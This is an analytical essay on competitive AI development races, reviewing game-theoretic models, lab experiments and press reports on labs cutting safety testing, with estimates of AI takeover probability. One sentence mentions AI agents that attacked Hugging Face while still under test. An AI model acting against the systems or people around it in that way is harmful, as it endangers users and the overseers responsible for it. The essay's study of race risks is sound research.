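The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. An enmity (*e*) of 0.4 means that a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

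The score in this model subtracts safety from capability, so precautions can only slow a team down. Some safety work also improves the product or protects a developer's lead, so the model is too harsh as a description of all safety work. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. A selfish developer would still do safety work that pays for itself, so the model is best read as describing safety work that doesn't.

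Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

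The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. The capability gap is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That would be worth about 0.5 to the runner-up, against 0.4 for letting the leader win. The leader would then get only about 0.25, because the rival's AI would be safe about half the time and the leader values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own. Cutting safety to 0.6 gets the leader 0.6.

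So the leader runs a 40% risk of disaster even though it is more capable and would like to be safer. Both teams would gain from a binding agreement to let the leader take every precaution, since the leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.5. If the lead narrows to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Real companies would revise their safety levels over time. Armstrong and colleagues describe each team cutting safety a little, seeing the others cut, and cutting a little more, but they solve only for where this ends. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, teams in the model make their decisions once and for all. Models in which rivals observe and respond to each other allow for restraint that this one rules out.

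The model also assumes that a team knows its own safety level, but current evaluations can't determine it. A developer that thinks it has cut safety to 0.9 may have cut it to 0.6. Overconfident developers would therefore take more risk than they intended.

### Rivals, enmity and knowledge

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams shows what makes the race more dangerous. With full information, the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) as long as μ is no larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues have similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. When μ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

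| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five increases the risk in every row. The reason is clearest in the case where nobody knows anything. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *esx*/μ. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, so the expected loss is *x*/*n*. Adding teams reduces this loss but doesn't change the gain. The two are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams take every precaution if this value is 1 or more.

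However, adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough. In that case, only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and teams can lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every team to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the two teams in the earlier example pledge half the prize to good causes, and each would value a successful AI at 0.8 if all its profits went to those causes. Enmity then falls in effect from 0.5 to about 0.28, which is less than the gap between the teams, so the leader can choose complete safety. Even after the donation, the leader's payoff rises to 0.9 and the runner-up's to 0.65. Getting the winner to pay would be difficult, since a company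 made that powerful by its AI might be able to ignore the courts.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. This makes sense in terms of Δ, because a leader may also discover that it is far enough ahead to relax. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a laboratory race game were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

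All these results assume that a single winner takes the prize, even if its lead is tiny. But according to an article in Lawfare, an AI arms race has no finish line, and knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors catch up. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, which sometimes outweighs the advantage of being first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci argue in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that developers may even wait too long, because each would like its rivals to do the risky experimenting.

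If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low, and teams in the model take more precautions. In the two-team example, an enmity of 0.3 or less would let the leader take every precaution. But a company that loses its customers whenever it falls a few months behind has a reason to keep cutting corners, even if the race has no final prize and never ends. Recursive self-improvement could also turn a small lead into a large one, and a developer that expects this will act as if the race has a finish line.

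### A crowded industry

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

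They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well try to win. The same logic applies in the stag hunt, where a developer whose rival is racing gets −18 by racing too and −26 by staying out.

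A company can believe that the race is bad for everyone, itself included, and still serve its own interest by competing. It can also sincerely want a law that slows every developer while refusing to slow down alone. This doesn't prove that a particular company's warnings are sincere, because a company that wanted rules only to burden its competitors might say the same things.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend enough of them on safety, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, though this would also leave fewer firms in control of a powerful technology. Dziuda also finds that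 if a single firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well.

Gan (2026) separates two reasons for going too fast in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A developer wants to win the prize, and it counts only its own share of the harm its speed might do to everyone. In a model with three developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Averaged over both orders of removing the two problems, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, these figures are 69% and 44%.

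These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of competition in the model high enough to produce that behavior. Any racing that the model's other motives don't explain is therefore attributed to competition. This means the figures can't distinguish a developer that raced because it underestimated the danger from one that raced because it feared its rivals.

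Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because learning that a rival is close behind makes a leader nervous about losing its lead, but publishing everything removes that lead. In practice developers publish late or hold back some results, and their findings also reach foreign competitors.

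### When cooperation becomes the better choice

Askell and colleagues give five conditions that would make a company willing to develop AI responsibly, expecting others to do the same: it trusts the others to cooperate, has a lot to gain if everyone does, loses little if it is the only one to cooperate, gains little by exploiting the others' restraint, and has a lot to lose if nobody cooperates.

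The 20% game shows how the conditions work together. If *q* is A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back, holding back is worth −26(1 − *q*) to A, and racing is worth −10*q* − 18(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above 8/18, or about 44%. If A could recover more easily from being left behind, so that holding back alone was worth −20 instead of −26, this threshold would drop to 17%. A penalty of 10 on racing alone would instead lower it from 44% to 29%. In the 5% game, no amount of trust is enough, because racing alone is worth 5 to A even when A is certain that B will hold back. The penalty on racing alone would have to be more than 5 before trust could make holding back the better choice.

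It is also harder to trust several rivals than one. A developer that is 80% sure each of five rivals will hold back, with each acting independently, is only 33% sure that all five will. If one rival racing is enough to make restraint fail, that is less than the 44% it needs. Askell and colleagues argue that close competition makes this worse, because a developer gains more by abandoning restraint when its rivals are just behind it.

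Openness about safety testing helps because a company that lets outsiders see how it tests its models gives rivals a reason to believe it is cooperating. This doesn't necessarily tell them how close behind it is, which matters because knowledge of rivals' capabilities was often dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a full safety report usually reveals a good deal about what a model can do.

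Cooperation is also less clear-cut than it looks in the tables. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies can invest in safety to different degrees, that an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell who has broken it, and that a company may underinvest without meaning to. A developer that shortens its tests by a few days with each release might end up testing as little as one that chose to race, without ever deciding to abandon safety.

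One-shot games may be too pessimistic a model, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and punish anyone who breaks it. That helps only if there is time to respond. If AI improves so quickly that the others can't catch up with the first developer to break away, the game is effectively one-shot again.

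## When could self-interested rivals slow down without being forced?

Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. Enforcement might be unnecessary if each company feared a disaster that would ruin it too, and could see whether its rivals were holding back. Two economic models from autumn 2026 help show how much fear that would take, but their results differ on whether voluntary restraint would last.

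### Keeping level with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability, *A*, is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, as alignment research advances or institutions become better prepared. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm goes above it, both firms face the same hazard, λ, which can grow as that firm moves further above the threshold.

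A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm *i*, with rival *j*, earns profits at the rate

e^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ)

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A firm's payoff is the sum of its profits over time, discounted at a rate *r* and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened yet:

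*V*ᵢ = ∫ e^(−*rt* − Λ) e^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ) d*t*

where Λ is the hazard accumulated up to time *t*. The firms care only about their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance at speed *g*, which keeps them exactly on it. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader slows down for it at whatever point benefits the leader most.

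### When holding back together pays

Suppose both firms are on the threshold and each earns profits of 1 a year. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) and they face no hazard, so each firm's payoff is

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β. The hazard then works like an addition to the discount rate, because next year's profits may never arrive. With a constant hazard above the threshold, each firm gets

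1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing pays at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing, so pacing together pays if the hazard is at least that large. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same rule applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

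Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example is easier to follow if each of its abstract time periods is ten years. A firm developing at full speed then raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. The discount rate is 30% a year, safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and the effective hazard is 9% a year. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace, so pacing is worth more when the hazard is above a cutoff of 5%. Pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 times current annual profits, while racing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.45 times. If the hazard were only 3%, racing would be worth about 4.35 times current annual profits, and both firms would prefer it.

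The cutoff is much higher in a booming industry. If racing would double both firms' profits every year, and safety still advanced at half speed, the hazard would have to reach about 35% a year before the firms preferred to slow down. People outside the firms might want a slowdown at a much lower hazard.

### Why firms may race even when pacing pays more

If a firm's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress hurts the firm's profits whether or not the firm slows down. By slowing, the firm therefore gives up the full benefit of its own progress, (1 − *g*)α. Always racing remains a best reply to a racing rival until the effective hazard exceeds this amount, which is 10% a year in the example. The two cutoffs produce three regions. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own.

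| Effective hazard | In the example | Strategies that form an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Under 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Over 10% a year | Only pacing |

In the lowest region, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so an agreement would not help and only a third party could slow them down. In the middle region, both prefer pacing together, but each will race if it expects the other to race, as in the stag hunt.

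A leader can test a rival's intentions at fairly low cost. Suppose the hazard is 9% and one firm is on the threshold, with a lead that its rival needs two years to close. If the leader paces until the rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 3.40 times its current annual profits, compared with 3.45 if it had raced from the start. The difference is small because the leader loses its lead but gains two years without risk. If the rival paces once it has caught up, the leader gets 3.70. On these numbers, slowing down first is worthwhile if the leader sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will reciprocate.

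A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm, which would then be the rival.

Pacing also becomes harder to start the longer the firms have raced. Existing models stay dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait. If the hazard is 9% whenever the frontier is above the threshold, two firms that are level would wait up to about 15 months for safety to catch up. If the wait would be longer, they do better to keep racing, even if each could rely on the other to pause.

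Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 80% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because a firm that kept to the threshold would give up little growth.

The model's weakest assumption is that both firms can see the safety threshold and know the hazard. Real developers have no such threshold to follow, so a company that wanted to go faster could sincerely believe that safety had already caught up.

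### What rivals can't see

Companies also keep their newest models private for a while. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a model and releasing it. A rival learns of the model only at release, so a firm can race at full speed while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap.

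Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag once the hazard reaches the upper one. In between, the firms can tolerate a lag up to a maximum length, which depends heavily on how much danger they perceive. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 9%, the formula gives a maximum of about six years. At 5.5%, just above the lower cutoff, it gives five months, so even an ordinary delay between training a model and releasing it could cause pacing to fail.

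In this version, an AI model earns no profits and creates no danger until its release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous while still being tested. Unreleased models can also help with research, which could widen a hidden lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through embedded evaluators.

In their earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm sees that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops can never restart, and danger comes only from further development. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where further progress would raise profits proportionally less than it raises the hazard. A firm can safely stop there because its rival would have no reason to continue alone. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival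 has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

Trust also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to go first. But even faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile again.

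### Three labs and a prize

Gan asks how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a speed limit that binds them all. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

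The hazard has two sources. A model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both dangers at every later level of capability. A year of it at the 5% share lowers the hazard by about 64%. Slowing down therefore makes each level less dangerous, because the labs know more when they reach it, but it also prolongs the danger, because they spend longer there.

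The labs go too fast partly because they compete for a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half of the industry's final value. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three were level. But if all three arrived a month earlier, no lab's odds would change, so the labs as a group gain nothing from the contest.

Each lab also ignores the harm its speed does to the other two, which is two-thirds of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

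Gan measures these forces by how much safety a lab demands in return for a month's delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate, *r*. A racing lab demands

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. This comes to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. A racing lab would turn down a delay that cut the hazard by 5 percentage points a month, although all three labs would gain if they accepted it together.

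### How much time a slowdown buys

Cutting research delays the end of the takeoff period less than one might expect. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that research speed depends on the square root of research compute. At a fixed share, a lab's research capacity therefore doubles every year. Racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months. If they spent *x*% instead, they would finish in *T* months, where

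2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or about 3.59, so *T* is 22.1. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, because a slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

The common rule that is best for the labs is far stricter. It limits capability research to 0.06% of compute, which gives 69 months in the formula. Compute grows about 2,900-fold in that time, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the lab had at the start.

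| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab cuts to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the other two | 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

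If the common rule also raised safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. The row for a year-long delay may be the most useful for policy, since a slowdown of almost six years is hard to imagine. A year-long delay removes well under half of the risk.

The risk also rises with the number of labs. In Gan's model, two racing labs would put 11% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53%. Four labs would put in 95%, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance would be 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a crowded industry is more dangerous. They divide fixed resources among more firms, whereas Gan gives each new lab its own compute, so the conclusion doesn't depend on either assumption.

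### One cautious lab, shared findings and the Accord

If one lab cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint accomplishes much less than a rule, but 18 percentage points is still a large reduction for one company to achieve.

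Most of that reduction comes from assuming that each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard, so the chance would fall to about 61% even if the other two ignored the cautious lab. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the frontier matters, so the same act by one of two equally advanced firms would achieve nothing unless its rival followed. A developer deciding whether to slow down alone would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth. The hazards probably add up if danger comes mainly from accidents inside each company, but the frontier matters most if it comes from the first system able to overpower people.

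The rivals' response is also uncertain. In Gan's model, when one lab shows a little restraint, its rivals slow a little if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. In the baseline case, the prize is exactly at the boundary between the two. More hopefully, Dziuda finds that rivals should follow a firm that credibly commits to caution.

If every lab published its capability findings at once, which is Gan's ideal form of open source, both the contest and the hazard externality would disappear. All the labs would share one frontier, so a lab that sped up would bring forward everyone's arrival and everyone's danger in the same proportion. It would then weigh the two as a common rule does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms only need to know how far their rivals have got, which an evaluator could tell them without revealing the rivals' methods.

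In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because it puts no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

The Accord could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, slightly lower than if one lab almost stopped. The labs would cancel part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75% of compute. But quintupling safety research is a lot to expect from audits. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that audits could also help by showing each company what its rivals have built, but Gan notes that the Accord doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results.

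### Numbers that nobody measured

Several of Gan's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group. It assumes three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of AI takeover if the companies proceed at full speed, or about 40% under strict risk limits. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

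Gan assumes the rest, including the growth of compute, the size of the prize and how the labs divide their compute. Few people outside the companies know the real division. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for companies to publish audited figures. It illustrates its proposal with a hypothetical split of 64% for capability research, 4% for other research and 19% for customers. Gan's labs earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, so they lose no revenue by moving chips from customers to research. This probably makes them race harder than real companies would.

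The low risk under the common rule depends mostly on how useful safety research is. Gan sets its usefulness by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and that safety knowledge keeps accumulating at the same rate. After 69 months, a model of any given capability is about 380 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research, compared with about five times less dangerous at the end of an 18-month race. No evidence shows that safety research would keep reducing the danger so steadily for almost six years. If the labs learned nothing from it, slowing down would only lengthen their exposure to danger, and they would not slow down even under the common rule.

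The model also can't reproduce its starting point, in which racing labs choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research, if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. No strength of contest produces that choice. A short takeoff packs the same risk into fewer months, which makes each month more dangerous and gives the labs a reason to get through it faster. This problem affects the model's fit to one number more than it affects the argument. With the contest at its original strength and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, the labs race even harder, and a common rule still lowers the risk from almost 80% to 10% or less.

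The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Discounting and the hazard externality would then be enough to push the labs past 50%, and Gan would not need competition for a prize to explain the race. This limit is a problem because surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although Gan's figure should be higher because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Still, someone who thinks the danger is modest can't use this model to blame the race on competition for a prize. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the model still works, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

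### Would a voluntary pledge hold?

In Gan's model, self-interested labs would not slow down without being forced. If every lab promised to keep to the pace a common rule would set, each would gain by breaking the promise. But these labs choose a research share once and never change it, so none can punish another for cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each keeps to the slower pace because it expects the other to race as soon as it speeds up, and that threat is enough whenever the firms do better going slowly together than racing. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide when companies can see one another's progress, and Gan's when a company could build a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

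In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough fear of catastrophe stops the race. But Gan adjusts the contest so that the labs race equally hard whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 75%, so comparing those two cases can't show whether fear slows them down.

This rough calculation applies Fudenberg and Koh's rule to Gan's levels of risk, assuming that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year, so racing together would pay more than pacing only if it multiplied profits more than sixfold every year. A 25% chance over the same period is a hazard of about 0.19 a year, and racing would pay more if it raised profits by more than about 47% a year, which an optimistic AI company might well expect. Whether the companies can restrain themselves could therefore depend on how great they believe the danger is.

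Even a pledge that holds at first may weaken with time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have a fixed top speed, so a cheat can't break away any faster after years of restraint than at the start. But chips keep accumulating during a real pause, so a later cheat could move faster. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this to an agreement between two countries, one of them six months behind. If the leader halted, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months once the pause had lasted two years. With less time to respond to cheating, each country has to spend more on monitoring, until the cost exceeds what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the countries from ever agreeing.

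## Has competition in fact made developers less careful?

Models of racing predict that close rivals will take less care over safety, but these predictions depend on invented payoffs and the assumption that players calculate perfectly. Researchers have therefore watched people play simulated races. Reporters, auditors and the companies themselves have also documented what developers did as competition grew.

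### Strangers in a race

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the study of the race game mentioned earlier. They paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

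The winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Racing therefore left both players worse off only in the two groups with higher risks.

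Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected less unsafe play with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and they expected a player's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. One reason may be that players could gain a lot by taking a small risk. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it even under the 90% maximum. That gamble yields 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

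The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 players. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.37 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe, so a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. When the analysis allows for interactions between the influences on a player's choice, the figure drops to between 1.8 and 1.9 for a player who had just chosen Safe.

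Even that figure may be too high, because two aggressive players who ignored each other would both choose Unsafe often, which would look like imitation. Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for differences between pairs and gives a figure of only about 1.3, which chance could more easily explain (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34%, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step behind instead lowered the estimated odds by about 16%. The paper is also inconsistent about the 10% group, which the researchers added later. According to one caption, these players chose Unsafe least, but the regressions suggest they chose it most.

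A larger problem is that every player had a rival. To test whether competition makes people less careful, the experiment would have needed some players to develop the technology alone, or with no prize for finishing first. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. So the experiment gives some evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by being reckless themselves, but it can't measure how much recklessness competition causes.

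### Language models and role-players

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the same game played by language models. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. All the models faced the same competition, so the large differences in caution must have come from the models themselves.

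It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues audited one small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race after a move. The effect of falling behind also depended on the instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. These results provide little evidence about how real executives behave, and they are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for them.

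Tabletop exercises use better-informed players and richer situations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. The facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilize the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

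That is more hopeful than a model in which rivals never cooperate. But the game's designers believed that races were dangerous and wrote the rules accordingly. The findings are also only the facilitators' impressions, with no comparison group. Tabletop exercises can show what players might try, such as stealing a rival's model, but they are a poor way to estimate how often real companies would try it.

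### Less time for tests

AI companies have changed their plans in response to rivals' products. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google prepared to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI, according to company documents that *The New York Times* described in January 2023. Google also planned a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of possible harms. Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said he would bring some releases forward.

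These cases are unusually good evidence because the companies changed course soon after a rival's move, and Altman said the rival was the reason. Neither case proves that a company skipped a particular test. But a faster review leaves less time to find problems, unless the company adds staff or the tests become more efficient.

OpenAI's testing times shrank. The company spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the company completed the tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in one week. To meet the launch date, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new test procedure for catastrophic risks. A representative of the team that ran the tests conceded that the schedule was compressed. According to Windows Central, OpenAI sent invitations to the launch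 party before the tests began, though a spokesman said that the company had not cut corners.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to test its models, where they once had months. According to Windows Central's article on the report, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, the company did this to keep its lead over rival labs. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is partly convincing, because software can make 50,000 attempts in an afternoon, while ten people who each try 50 prompts a day would need 100 days. But software is much better at repeating known tests than at producing new ones, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing.

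Safety research also lost out on resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received it. The broken promise shows that OpenAI put other uses of its chips ahead of safety research, but not that it did so because of competition, since a company with no rivals might also prefer to spend scarce chips on products.

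### Late reports

The safety documents that developers publish with new models, known as model cards or system cards, sometimes come late. In 2025 several appeared after the public could use the model, and one never appeared.

| System | Release in 2025 | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2 | February 25 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 |
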